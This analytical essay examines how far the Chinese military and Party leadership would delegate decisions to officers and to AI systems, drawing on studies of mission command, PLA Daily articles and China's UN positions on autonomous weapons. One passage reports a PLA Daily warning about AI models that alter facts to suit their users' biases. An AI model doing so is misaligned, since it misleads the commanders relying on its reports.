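One of its examples is well suited to rules set in advance. A 1996 agreement forbids Chinese and Indian troops to open fire within two kilometres of the line that separates them. A committee could put that limit into a weapon's software, which might follow it more reliably than soldiers who are being pelted with stones. In the South China Sea, by contrast, how aggressively a ship should behave depends on Beijing's policy at the time, so a rule approved in advance may be wrong within days.

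If the ship is in contact with headquarters, Beijing can change the system's settings as quickly as it can change the captain's orders. If an enemy jams the ship's communications, both the system and the captain have only Monday's instructions. But the captain can guess what his superiors would now want if he hears a foreign broadcast announcing a ceasefire or notices that the other side's ships have turned for home. The system can do so only if someone designed it to.

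Its designers could instead make it hold fire and call the captain whenever the situation looks unusual. In the missile example, he would have well under a minute to respond, and the missile could destroy the ship while the system waited for him. Before it knows what kind of crisis the ship will be in, the committee therefore has to choose between a system more likely to shoot down a pilot who meant no attack and one more likely to let a missile through.

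## Suspicion of initiative and the record on mission command

The Party-control argument assumes that the PLA distrusts initiative in people. If it does, a captain who has lost contact with Beijing can guess what his superiors would want but may not be allowed to act on the guess. The PLA's treatment of its officers and sergeants is a test of that assumption.

Most of the evidence concerns mission command, a style in which superiors set the aim and subordinates choose how to reach it. Suppose a brigade commander tells a battalion to seize a crossroads by noon so that the rest of the brigade can drive through. The battalion finds the road blocked, but another junction nearby is undefended. Under mission command, the battalion commander takes the other junction, because he knows the brigade needs a way through. A commander who expects detailed orders reports the blockage and waits for new ones,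 which may not arrive if the enemy is jamming his radio.

Under mission command, a battalion commander's superior sets the goal, the resources and the deadline, and the battalion commander chooses the means. He does not decide whether the brigade should advance. The idea dates from the 19th century, when Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff, recognized that one man could no longer direct a large army across an extended battlefield. The German army wrote it into its drill regulations in 1888. In principle it is compatible with Party rule, since the Party could set the aims of a war and leave the methods to its officers. But it requires officers who can make decisions alone and superiors who tolerate some bad ones.

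### Four officers study an American idea

In 2022, *China Military Science* published an article by four PLA officers on foreign theories of mission command and their implications. Larry Wortzel examined it in *The PLA and Mission Command* (Association of the United States Army, 2024). He considers the article important partly because the journal belongs to the Academy of Military Science, which advises the Central Military Commission directly. One of the four officers, Huang Changjian, was a colonel and an assistant chief of staff in a group army, one of the PLA's large field formations. The others, Shi Fuxiang, Liu Xiaoliang and Wang Fei, worked at military colleges.

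The Chinese officers divided the American history of mission command into four stages. These were the US Army's field regulations of 1905, which told leaders not to instruct subordinates in how to carry out an order, an operations manual of 1982, a manual on mission command of 2003, and two more detailed explanations in 2012. The officers were impressed by the 2003 manual's accounts of twelve battles, from Arbela in 331 BC to Buna in 1942, which illustrated the use of mission command or the failure to use it. But they never asked why the US Army had to explain the idea twice more after 2003. Wortzel wonders whether some American commanders had misunderstood or resisted it. If so, armies without political commissars can also be reluctant to let subordinates decide.

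The four implied that the PLA should study mission command and perhaps adopt it, and they cited Engels, Mao and Xi in support. They cited Engels for the claim that people and their will, rather than weapons, win wars. They quoted Mao's description of war as a contest between two commanders, which the one with the better judgement wins. They argued that mission command shows confidence in Marxist dialectics, because a subordinate has to examine the conflicting sides of his own initiative. They also used Xi's statements that military leaders should show initiative, encourage it in subordinates and understand directions from above. Their discussion of mission command ends with the words "creativeness and flexibility", which echo Xi's speeches.

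Wortzel interprets all this as protection against criticism for praising a Western method, and he is probably right that the writers wanted that protection. But PLA writing on other subjects is also full of homage to the Party, so some of the homage here may be habit. Protection was also easy to find, because China's leader had already asked for much of what the writers recommended.

### Why the Party might resist

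Wortzel nevertheless thinks that mission command seems "anathema" in the political culture of the Party and the PLA. One of his reasons is a 2013 speech in which Xi told political commissars that the PLA must support the Party unswervingly and advance its science and technology. Xi did not urge them to grasp a commander's intent or to carry out missions creatively. Wortzel concludes that Xi wants innovation in weapons and research but not in military operations. The omission is weak evidence for that, especially in a speech to officers whose main job is political work. The statements by Xi that the four officers quoted are more direct evidence, and they suggest that he does want innovation in operations.

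His evidence about incentives is stronger. The commissar controls promotions and awards, and keeps files on the political reliability of everyone in the unit, including the commander. Units hold study groups that isolate people who do not adopt the Party's view, and sessions where members criticize one another and confess their own deviations. After twenty years in this system, an officer has learned to treat departing from guidance as a fault. At headquarters, he may not know whether taking the second junction was initiative or disobedience until he knows how his superiors feel about it.

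Wortzel's historical comparisons support his argument less well. Hitler apparently resented the German army's tradition of mission command because he thought it detracted from his absolute control. Yet according to Defense News' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025), the regime's propaganda units in the army do not seem to have interfered with commanders' authority over operations, and mission command worked well for the Germans in the Second World War. A dictatorship can therefore demand personal loyalty from its officers and still let them choose their methods, at least for a time. The PLA does supervise its officers more closely, since commissars share command of their units.

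Other Chinese texts offer mixed evidence that the PLA accepts mission command. In a 2021 PLA Daily article that Wortzel cites, Dong Wei wrote that superiors should define the intention and the tasks, and that subordinates should decide independently how to complete them. But a 2015 PLA manual on mobile ground operations calls for commanders to be flexible without discussing mission command or commander's intent. Wortzel therefore doubts that the PLA has formally accepted the idea. Wirth disagrees, and describes mission command as the model that Chinese military doctrine prescribes, but says Xi's centralization of power runs counter to it. They may disagree partly because the 2015 manual is older than the PLA's current trial doctrine for joint operations. If Wirth is right, the PLA has already accepted initiative in its doctrine, and the obstacle is how Xi runs the military.

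### Three possible futures

RAND, an American research institute, published a study of Chinese military writings about command in October 2025. Its authors found that the PLA expects new technology and floods of battlefield data to put growing demands on human decision-makers. Some PLA researchers propose mission command as the solution, because lower-level officers could decide faster and carry on when headquarters is out of reach. In a later summary, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...*, describe three ways in which Beijing might respond:

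- **Full adoption.** Beijing decides that centralized command is no longer viable and trusts its officers with more authority. The PLA becomes faster and more resilient, which might embolden its leaders to use force.
- **Stunted adoption.** Senior leaders embrace mission command, but mid-level commanders lack faith in their subordinates. Units experiment inconsistently, and senior commanders more often bypass the levels in between.
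- **Continued centralization.** The Party puts political control first, and the PLA itself resists delegation. Decisions stay slow and inflexible, and troops may become less willing to fight.

They call all three futures plausible and give no odds. Their firmest forecast is that the PLA's adoption of mission command will "likely be uneven and incomplete", which is closest to the second future. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, a co-author, told Defense News that there was "ample evidence" that Chinese strategists were advocating mission command, and that some units were trying it in some exercises. He did not know how widely the PLA was adopting it, but thought the Party would "almost certainly" continue to put its own control first.

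According to the study, the experiments involve special operations forces and warships in distant waters, while nuclear, space and cyber forces are likely to stay under tight control even if other units gain some freedom. This pattern makes sense if Beijing loosens control where supervision is difficult and keeps it where one mistake could have enormous consequences. But distant warships fit this explanation imperfectly, because a captain in the Indian Ocean could also start a serious crisis. The navy used to deal with that risk partly by sending extra headquarters officers on long submarine voyages.

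In the stunted future, commanders themselves may block delegation even when the Party supports it. Suppose Beijing tells a brigade commander to let his battalions choose their own routes. He expects to be blamed for a bad choice, so he demands a report every ten minutes and approves each turn. In practice, the battalion commanders cannot choose their routes, although the Party's leaders wanted them to and no commissar objected. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues warn that micromanagement could have this effect even if Beijing fully embraced mission command. American commanders also have a reputation for micromanaging, despite decades of official doctrine against it.

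Outsiders may find it hard to tell stunted adoption of mission command from continued centralization. A general who bypassed his colonels and directed a platoon by video link might be making up for distrustful colonels in a half-reformed army, or his army might never have tried to reform. Defense News associates such bypassing with continued centralization, while the paper's own summary puts it under stunted adoption. Observers would need to know whether Beijing had told the colonels to delegate.

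According to Beauchamp-Mustafaga, PLA advocates of mission command would deny that Beijing must choose, and say it can "have its cake and eat it too" by decentralizing execution and keeping control "when it matters". Their argument works for the battalion at the crossroads, where any sensible route serves the Party's purpose. It works less well for a coastguard dispute or a blockade, where the way an officer carries out an order can change its political meaning. The RAND researchers themselves worry that some units in a half-reformed PLA would exceed their authority in a crisis.

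### Training, purges and the cost of being wrong

A more recent report by Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington examines how well the PLA might fight. Its title, *Peace Disease*, refers to the PLA's lack of combat experience. The report concluded that dual command "could limit rapid response and initiative during wartime" and might cause disagreement and confusion in combat. It also concluded that the PLA would probably have trouble with targets it has not planned for, which demand quick judgement from the people nearest to them.

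Jones and colleagues draw partly on interviews with military personnel from the United States, Taiwan, India and three other countries who had dealt with the PLA directly. These people know a good deal about how Chinese crews behave, but a foreign pilot who sees a Chinese fighter turn away cannot tell whether its pilot, his commander or someone in Beijing made the decision. Jones and colleagues also focused on the PLA's weaknesses because they thought other analysts paid too much attention to its improvements. They qualify most of their findings on command with "could" or "likely", and those findings are better read as warnings about what may go wrong than as a balanced estimate.

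Some of their details nonetheless suggest how an army can discourage initiative without forbidding it. According to *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026), a news article on the report, exercises often follow a script, and Chinese studies have dismissed heavily scripted pilot training as "nanny-style". Officers work in a culture where one mistake can end a career. Xi's purges have removed experienced commanders and left weaker ones who show less initiative and depend more on central decisions. The purges are continuing. In October 2026 the Party's central committee ratified the expulsion of 16 senior officers (Morris, M'Ba and Ho, *PLA Watch #27*, 2026).

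An example with invented numbers shows how strong the incentive to wait can be. Suppose an officer values a successful independent decision at 5, for the praise it earns, and a failure at −100, because it ends his career. If he is right nine times out of ten, acting alone gives him an average of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5. Asking for orders gives him 0, so he asks. He would have to be right more than 95 per cent of the time for acting alone to be the better choice. Yet an officer who is right nine times out of ten may be very useful to the army.

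An army with such incentives could lack initiative even if its leaders sincerely wanted more of it. The purges probably make the problem worse by making the penalty for failure harsher, or at least less predictable. Party politics therefore helps make officers cautious, but through fear for their careers rather than a rule against delegation.

### Sergeants with skills and little authority

In many Western armies, sergeants make tactical decisions every day. The PLA historically had no comparable corps of professional sergeants. It relied on short-term conscripts and on officers who handled training, discipline and tactical leadership. In Small Wars Journal's *The Limits of China's NCO Corps and Future Warfare* (2026), Paola De La Rosa-Lloret, a US Army sergeant major, traces this arrangement to the PLA's revolutionary origins and the Party's desire for firm control.

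The PLA has since trained many sergeants to run radar networks, maintain missiles and manage digital command equipment. De La Rosa-Lloret finds that their technical skill has grown faster than their authority to make tactical decisions. A sergeant may know better than anyone else in the unit why a radar is producing false contacts, but an officer will usually decide how to respond. De La Rosa-Lloret relies on other researchers' studies of PLA personnel, which are better evidence of sergeants' formal roles than of what they do when their officer is absent.

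The PLA has tried giving sergeants more responsibility. Wortzel cites a PLA Daily account of a 2018 exercise in which trainee sergeants ran a whole missile-firing unit and filled the post of firing officer. In earlier drills they had only carried out an instructor's orders at their own positions. PLA Daily called the exercise a "baby step". But the sergeants still launched on order, so they were practising how to manage a unit more than how to decide whether it should fire.

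De La Rosa-Lloret also compares China with Russia, whose senior officers often intervened in tactical decisions early in the invasion of Ukraine and slowed their forces down. She warns against treating this as a prediction about China, since the two armies have different equipment, circumstances and paths of reform. But the comparison shows that an army can modernize its weapons and still have junior leaders who struggle when a plan fails.

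### The contrary case

China's leaders have complained for years that their officers show too little judgement. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Blasko (2019) described a large body of official Chinese writing in which senior leaders acknowledged serious shortcomings in the PLA's ability to command and fight. The best-known complaint, the "five incapables" of 2015, is that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Mission command requires nearly the same skills, which suggests that the leadership wants officers who can make decisions as well as obey.

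Elsa Kania, who made an early version of the reluctance claim, describes the PLA's response in *Command Confrontation* (2025). She reports that the PLA introduced more realistic exercises against specialized opposing forces and tried to improve decision-making among frontline commanders. It wants them to exercise "subjective initiative", a Marxist phrase for people's capacity to shape events through their own judgement. In November 2024, PLA Daily published an article about making full use of this quality in frontline commanders. PLA commentators still admit that the military has not fully resolved the five incapables, but Kania argues that outsiders should not dismiss a decade of progress.

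She thinks the PLA combines centralized strategic command with room for commanders to respond to a confused battlefield. Its theatre commands, the regional joint headquarters set up in 2016, appear to be training for a mix of the two that varies by mission and level of command. Hinckley's report that missile battery commanders have greater freedom would fit this account.

In her Harvard dissertation, *China's Command Revolution*, Kania disputes the common expectation that an army under Party control will struggle to innovate and will keep a rigid, highly centralized style of command. She traces changes in the PLA's command theories, organization, political work, information systems and training, and considers them large enough to call a revolution. In her view, the PLA can, "within certain limits", be centrally controlled and also allow more initiative and decentralized fighting. China's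 leaders adjust the balance between political control and autonomy for different kinds and levels of warfare, according to the risks and benefits.

Kania finds it puzzling that so much changed without a war to force it. She considers several explanations, including strategic culture, relations between the Party and the army, and imitation of foreign forces, but prefers one based on ideas about technology. In her account, leaders set priorities, military and scientific experts develop concepts of how technology will change war, and those concepts reshape command. If she is right, Beijing could give its officers more latitude if it came to believe a future war would require it, even if it trusted them no more than before.

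The main weakness of her case, which its rivals share, is its reliance on Chinese writings. She uses textbooks, journals and media, along with episodes from the PLA's history and recent operations. A textbook that calls for initiative is good evidence of what officers are meant to learn, but weaker evidence of what a major will do when his radio fails. Wortzel's work and the RAND study also rely largely on Chinese writings, so much of the disagreement is about how to interpret the same kind of material.

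Analysts also disagree about how much the Party wants better fighters. Heath (2025), in *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness*, argues that the PLA remains focused on upholding Party rule rather than preparing for war. If he is right, Beijing may accept clumsy command to keep the army loyal. Kania's account holds only if China's leaders care enough about battlefield performance to give up some control for it. The five incapables suggest that the leaders do care, but their remedy is not always more freedom. According to ASPI's *The People's Liberation Army* (2026), Xi attributes poor leadership to insufficient political education and prescribes more of it, although soldiers already spend a large part of their working week on it.

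Xi may see no contradiction in this. An officer who has fully absorbed the Party's aims could be safer to trust with a decision. Mission command also depends on a shared outlook, since a battalion commander who understands the brigade's purpose is safer to trust to act alone. But political study does not teach an officer to recognize an ambush, and an officer who has learned to repeat the approved answer may be worse at reporting that a plan has failed.

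The record therefore supports a narrower claim than general suspicion of initiative. China's leaders keep political and strategic decisions for themselves, but they ask frontline officers to use more judgement and allow some of them to do so. In the system they run, however, a wrong decision can end an officer's career, so many officers have good reason to wait for orders. It is a separate question whether any of this applies to machines, which have no careers to lose.

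## Which decisions Chinese writers and officials would leave to machines

Chinese officers have argued in print for years about how much a machine should decide, and some go through the decisions one by one. Their articles don't show what the PLA has authorized, but they appeared in the army's own newspaper and journals, where any PLA taboo on delegating to machines ought to be visible. China's diplomats have told other governments which weapons they would ban and which decisions they think people should keep.

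### Three levels and an exception

In PLA Daily on 18 April 2019, Yuan Yun, Gao Dongming and Zhang Yujun of the Academy of Military Science published one of the most specific proposals. Iida, a researcher at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, translates their title as *Also Discuss "Autonomous Decision Making" by Intelligentized Command* in his study *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*. The "also" suggests they were joining an existing argument. Iida's study was first published in Japanese in 2020, and most of the articles he discusses date from 2018 to early 2020.

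Yuan and colleagues treat command as three levels, with a different role for the machine at each:

| Level | Decisions | Role of the machine | What people keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | Choosing targets and permitting attacks, for example in air, missile and network defence | Holds command authority | Direct command if the action is politically sensitive, has a special objective or takes place in a complex environment |
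| Campaign | Planning operations, assigning tasks, choosing targets, allocating resources | Takes over part of the authority | The rest of the authority |
| Strategy | Personnel, when to start and end fighting, weapons that can cause mass casualties | Assists | Final authority, however much AI improves |

Three members of the institute that advises the Central Military Commission recommended in the army's newspaper that machines should command some engagements. At the tactical level, they would give the machine permission to fire, which is delegation in the strict sense. They thought this transfer of authority was already accelerating, and they wanted it for air and missile defence because people react too slowly. Such an article would be surprising if the military were generally reluctant to delegate.

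The exception for political sensitivity, however, would leave even a small, fast decision to humans. Of the proposals Iida describes, it comes closest to the Party-control argument. It could also be very broad. A missile heading for a warship in mid-ocean meets none of the three conditions, but in the Taiwan Strait, with airliners overhead and foreign patrols nearby, an engagement could easily be both politically sensitive and complex. If commanders interpreted the exception broadly, they would make the decisions themselves in most of the engagements likely to matter in a crisis.

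Someone also has to recognize that an action is sensitive before the machine takes it. A headquarters could do this in advance, for example by forbidding automatic fire near certain islands for a week, and a machine can apply that rule. Recognition is harder when an action becomes sensitive only during the engagement, for instance because the pilot of an approaching aircraft is defecting. To catch such cases, an officer would have to watch every engagement, which would sacrifice some of the speed that was the reason for delegating.

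It is less clear what machines would decide at the campaign level. Choosing targets appears at both the tactical and the campaign level, but deciding which of six incoming missiles to shoot first is very different from deciding which of six air bases to bomb. A "partial" transfer of authority might mean that software proposes the air bases and a general chooses among them, which is decision support. It might also mean that when the enemy destroys a launcher, software automatically reassigns its targets to another launcher, which would be delegation, though within a plan that a person had approved.

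Yuan and colleagues are firmest about strategy, where they want people to keep the final say even if AI improves rapidly. Better engineering would therefore not remove this limit, whereas the reluctance Metcalf describes would apparently end once the PLA had solved the problem of control. When Yuan and colleagues refer to "personnel", they could mean appointing officers or committing troops. If they mean appointments, they are reserving for people the Party's main means of controlling the army, though hardly anyone had proposed letting a machine appoint officers.

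### Forecasts of decisions without people

Li Minghai went much further in PLA Daily three months earlier, on 15 January 2019. According to Iida, he divided the "intelligentized decisions" of the future into three kinds. In human-machine decisions, people make the high-level choices that require some artistry, while machines process the data. In "cloud brain" decisions, a network connects scattered units and is central to commanding them. The network can reconfigure itself after a cyberattack and keep making decisions. In "neural network decisions", AI has become more self-aware and makes strategic decisions without human involvement.

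The last forecast covers what Yuan and colleagues reserve for people. It depends on neural networks improving a great deal, and Li was predicting what AI would do more than recommending that China let it. Howard Wang and John Dotson (2019), in *The "Algorithm Game" and Its Implications for Chinese War Control*, identified him as a senior colonel at the National Defense University and a deputy secretary of its Party committee. If the Party considered machine decisions at the strategic level unthinkable, a man in that post would be unlikely to forecast them in PLA Daily, but his article does not show that the Party would accept them.

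His "cloud brain" is easier to reconcile with Party control. If Beijing set the network's aims and could override it, the system would resemble the centralized automation that Mayer expects.

Other writers in Iida's study divide the work differently. Li Fenglei, who worked at a research institute of the state-owned missile maker China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, expected people to withdraw to the rear to decide strategy and command the campaign while machines did the tactical fighting. Zhao Xiangang and You Bitao expected machines to become partners of human forces rather than their servants, and sometimes to carry out missions independently. Zhou Xiaocheng and Gao Dongming described unmanned systems that autonomously search for targets, tell friend from foe and attack. The name Gao Dongming also appears on Yuan's article, but the two positions are compatible, since someone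 can insist on human control of strategy and still want weapons that find their own targets.

Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces put more emphasis on people. He argued that machines cannot match human creativity and flexibility, so people will remain the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare". But a designer can control a weapon without approving each shot. A PLA Daily article of 4 July 2019 stated this idea openly, arguing that intelligent weapons do not reduce the human role, because people have transferred some of their own functions into the weapon. On this view, almost any weapon would count as being under human control, since somebody designed it. A promise to preserve the human role therefore means little unless the writer also specifies when a person can intervene.

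Some proposals leave out Yuan's exception where it matters most. In February 2020, PLA Daily published an article by Li Zhanghai and two co-authors on miniature drones that could carry explosives and kill chosen individuals in what they called "decapitation" actions. An attack by one such drone is tactical in scale, but if it killed a president, it could end any prospect of negotiations. Yuan's exception would require a person to command that attack directly, but Iida mentions no such condition in the drone proposal.

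Iida concluded that the writers had reached no consensus on how to divide decisions between people and AI. They used at least three different Chinese terms for deciding jointly with a machine. Most of them expected people and AI to complement each other, and the belief that people should have the final say at high levels remained "firmly entrenched". Iida also found that none of them thought AI would have only a minor effect on war. They disagreed about how high up the chain of command machines should be used.

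### What the surveys counted

*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study for CNA, an American research organization that advises the US military, gives a rough idea of how common these opinions are. It examined 52 articles by Chinese writers from 2017 to 2020. Most favoured keeping people in control, and a minority would take them out of the loop.

The majority is good evidence that human control is the conventional position among people who write about intelligentized warfare, but weaker evidence about what they would let a machine do. Yuan's article supports human control of strategy but also advocates letting machines command missile defence, so it could count on either side, depending on the decision in question. The 52 articles are also not a representative sample of officers' views, because the subject attracts enthusiasts. The existence of the minority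 matters more than its exact size, because it shows that Chinese writers could publish the case for removing people from decisions.

Takagi surveyed everything PLA Daily published on military theory in 2023, rather than searching for articles about AI, so he could see how much attention AI received as well as what the writers thought of it. Intelligentization came up in 132 of the roughly 370 articles, or about 36 per cent. Of these, 40 discussed military decision-making, 27 unmanned weapons, 14 operations to influence what people think, and 10 awareness of the battlefield. The newspaper's theorists thus wrote more often about decisions at headquarters than about the weapons that dominate foreign debates about autonomy.

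Some of the writers expected machines to take over decision-making in three phases. In the first, a commander would use a language model trained on records of past wars to find wars like the one he was fighting. In the second, AI would follow the commander's guidance to draft reconnaissance plans, firing plans and eventually entire operational plans. In the third, AI would work through the whole process from planning to combat and dominate battlefield decisions.

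These phases follow the stages of an operation, whereas Yuan's levels follow how much is at stake. Under Yuan's scheme, being excellent at missile defence would not qualify a machine to make strategic decisions. The three phases, however, treat drafting good plans as a step towards directing the battle. "Dominate" is still an imprecise word, and someone who expects AI to dominate decisions on the battlefield could consistently want people to decide whether to fight at all.

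The writers had two main reasons for thinking AI would reach the last phase. First, language models had outscored 90 per cent of candidates in the American bar exam and 99 per cent in a biology olympiad, so they might also outdo most commanders. Second, AlphaGo learned the board game Go partly from human games and beat the best human players, and then AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself, beat AlphaGo. By analogy, AI might learn to fight future wars without studying past ones. The analogy has a serious gap because Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, while a simulated war is only as accurate as its designers' assumptions about how the enemy will behave.

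The game analogy also led to the idea that one day only AI will be able to defeat AI. A Chinese leadership that sincerely wanted people to direct battles might still abandon that limit on delegation if it became convinced that an automated enemy would beat human commanders every time.

PLA Daily published the opposite view in the same year. Some writers argued that people would remain the supreme rulers of the battlefield until the "technological singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Others doubted that AI, given its present limitations, could replace people, and would use it only to help draft, simulate and improve plans. Takagi also cites a call to regulate AI's behaviour by keeping a human in the loop.

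The two surveys cannot show whether the PLA's writers became more or less willing to delegate between 2020 and 2023. Pollpeter and Kerrigan selected articles on intelligentized warfare from several years, while Takagi reviewed one newspaper's entire output for a single year and did not sort the writers into supporters and opponents of human control. Measuring a change in the balance of opinion would require classifying comparable articles from both periods by the same criteria.

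### Deciding what the commander sees

Chinese writers show the least reluctance about letting machines decide what information reaches the commander. An article in PLA Daily on 11 February 2020 contrasted informatized war, with its "humans in the loop", with intelligentized war, which would have "data in the loop". Its writer wanted machines to take over cleaning data, searching for information and recognizing patterns, with people assisting them, the reverse of the usual arrangement in a decision-support system.

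Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng developed the idea in PLA Daily on 24 November 2026. They wrote that commanders used to piece together a battle from fragments but will soon have far too much information. In their view, algorithms should judge how reliable and recent each item is, discard the irrelevant ones and rank the rest, giving the commander finished intelligence instead of raw data. They would have machines handle quantity and the human brain handle quality, so that people can concentrate on strategic judgement, weighing values and creative thought.

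This is a sensible division of labour, but it gives the machine more influence than the formula implies. If software receives ten thousand reports and passes on twenty, the commander judges only those twenty. If one of the discarded reports said that a convoy was carrying refugees, he may deliberate carefully and still attack it. The PLA's writers are aware that software can mislead the people it advises. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 PLA Daily called for action against the "severe threat" of AI models that alter facts to suit their users' biases. That warning is a reason to check the software's reports, but it does not require a person to do the sorting.

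Zhang and Meng also describe soldiers, drones, reconnaissance platforms and command centres as a network of nodes that do not wait passively for instructions. Each node observes, assesses threats and the situation, and shares its conclusions. If the enemy destroys a command post, the other nodes can maintain what the writers call a basic cycle of battlefield "cognition". Zhang and Meng do not mention permission to fire, so a drone that has lost its headquarters could go on identifying ships and reporting them to other drones without being allowed to attack.

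However, an article in the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, warned on 7 May 2020 that human supervision might weaken greatly or disappear, first in tactical decisions and eventually in strategic ones. The writer imagined a fully automated war in which AI quickly picks out targets, from missile silos to aircraft carriers, and designs the strikes against them. The other side would have so little time to respond that it would be tempted to strike first. An error in an automated strategic decision could then be devastating. Yuan's three levels depend on an army being able to stop delegating at a chosen point. The article's warning suggests that it may not be able to, because fast tactical machines leave strategic leaders less time to think.

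### A general's case for automating decisions

In August 2026, Bloomberg reported on two new articles in *China Military Science*, and the Ukrainian news site Internetua carried the report in translation. In one, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, argued that the PLA should use algorithms to create optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. In the other, scholars from his university and the National University of Defense Technology proposed strengthening joint decisions by people and machines, with algorithms helping commanders process information and develop plans.

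Zhu's article carries more weight than most of the earlier ones because he is a general who runs a college specializing in communications and the command of ground forces, and he was recommending automation rather than predicting it. But "decisions in real time" could include anything from switching a radio network to another frequency when the enemy jams it to launching a missile. Bloomberg's report does not specify which decisions Zhu meant, so his article is strong evidence of enthusiasm for automation but only weak evidence of willingness to automate the firing of weapons.

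The word "optimal" may matter as much. Three months later, Zhang and Meng advised commanders to stop looking for the best plan, because it keeps changing in a fast battle. They wanted software to quickly list the possible plans, with the chances and costs of each, so that the commander could choose the most adaptable one.

An example with invented numbers illustrates this difference. Plan A has an 80 per cent chance of capturing an island and would lose 30 ships. Plan B has a 65 per cent chance and would lose 10. Which plan is better depends on the island's value. If that value, measured in ships, is V, plan A is worth 0.8V − 30 and plan B is worth 0.65V − 10. Plan A is better only if 0.15V is greater than 20, so the island must be worth more than about 133 ships.

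No algorithm can work out V, the value of the island, from radar data. If software shows the commander both plans with their odds and losses, he has to decide what the island is worth. If it shows him only the "optimal" plan, someone has already chosen V, perhaps an engineer who needed a number to make the program run. The commander can still reject that plan, but if he approves it, he may not realize that he is also accepting a judgement about how many ships to lose. Writers who leave value judgements to people and optimization to machines therefore need to explain how people's values get into the machine. A Party committee or the chairman could set V in advance.

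The articles of 2026 do not show a simple move towards automation. In the same period, PLA Daily published both the essay by Sheng Fei and colleagues on "micro-decision centres" that act within preset rules and the article that left final responsibility to people. The newspaper has said for years that AI will not replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, thinks this assurance may no longer hold. Senior specialists now also write about very advanced AI. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* is a translation of a January 2025 article on war in an age of artificial general intelligence by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University. Hu, who held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system.

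### What China has told other governments

China's diplomats sound stricter than many of these officers, until one looks at their definitions. In April 2018, at United Nations talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, they said that China would support a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. They did not propose to ban their development. In a working paper for the same talks, they listed five characteristics of the weapons they had in mind:

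- The weapon carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

A weapon must have all five characteristics to meet this definition. A drone that hunts for enemy radars by itself is autonomous in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't meet the definition because it attacks only radars rather than killing regardless of target. It also fails to meet it if its operator can recall it. A ship's automatic missile defences don't qualify either, because an officer can switch them off. Few armies would want a weapon that did meet the definition, because it might attack its own side and nobody could stop it. China could accept a ban on such weapons without giving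 up much that its officers have asked for. Pollpeter and Kerrigan also note that China's stance at the United Nations is limited.

In December 2021, China submitted a position paper on military AI that urged countries to ensure that weapon systems always remain under human control and that people can suspend them at any time. Taken literally, this would rule out Li Minghai's decisions without people, and it would be hard to apply to any weapon that has to operate out of contact. But the paper was advice to governments in general and created no legal obligation for China. It also did not define human control or require a person to approve each attack. An officer who can switch off a swarm of drones controls it in one sense, even if he does not know which vehicle it will hit next.

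Chinese diplomats combined the two approaches in a July 2022 working paper, which distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones. Unacceptable weapons had the same five characteristics as in 2018. An acceptable weapon could be highly autonomous if it stayed under human control, people could suspend it at any time, and it complied with the law of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

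Many weapons belong to neither category. An unmanned submarine might be able to tell a warship from a ferry and attack only warships, but be too deep to receive a radio message for twelve hours. It does not qualify as acceptable because its commanders cannot suspend it at any time, but it does not count as unacceptable either, because it does not kill indiscriminately. The 2022 paper does not classify such a submarine. Autonomy is most useful in weapons that lose contact with headquarters, but those weapons should also worry the Party most if it wants a supervised person to be able to intervene.

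China has been selective about other international statements. It endorsed a general call for responsible use at a summit on military AI in The Hague in February 2023, but not the more detailed Blueprint for Action that about 60 countries supported at the next summit, in Seoul in September 2024. Neither China nor the United States endorsed the declaration at a third summit, in Spain in February 2026. None of these texts was legally binding, so China's absence from the last two does not show that it rejected human control, but it does suggest that China is reluctant to accept detailed limits drafted by other governments.

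The Seoul document called for countries to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about the use of nuclear weapons. That could include the warning systems that report an attack and the procedures that transmit a launch order. Xi's statement with Biden two months later, in November, is narrower and covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A leader could launch because software had mistakenly reported incoming missiles, or order a launch and let software choose the targets, without breaking that promise.

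The two leaders' statement was a political commitment, with no way to check whether either side complied. They also agreed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but named no other decision that must stay with people. That left each government to decide for itself what prudence requires for conventional missiles, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. Negotiators have not yet agreed which of those decisions must stay with people. In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presented an American and a Chinese author's views on steps the two countries could still take on acceptable uses of AI in national security.

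### Where the reluctance lies

Chinese officers and diplomats are most clearly reluctant to delegate the highest-level decisions. Yuan and colleagues would never give a machine the final say over starting a war, ending one or using weapons of mass destruction, and Xi has publicly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Li Minghai's forecast is an exception, but it concerns a technology that did not exist when he wrote. This shared reluctance is only weak evidence that Party control is the cause, because Biden affirmed the same principle for nuclear weapons, and the US military has no political commissars.

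Chinese writers and officials show almost no reluctance to let machines sort intelligence, draft plans or shoot down incoming missiles. Even writers who disagree about nearly everything else want AI to do at least some of this work. If the Party objected whenever a machine acted without a decision from someone it supervises, it would have clear grounds to object to automated missile defence. Yuan's article instead treats missile defence as the obvious task to delegate.

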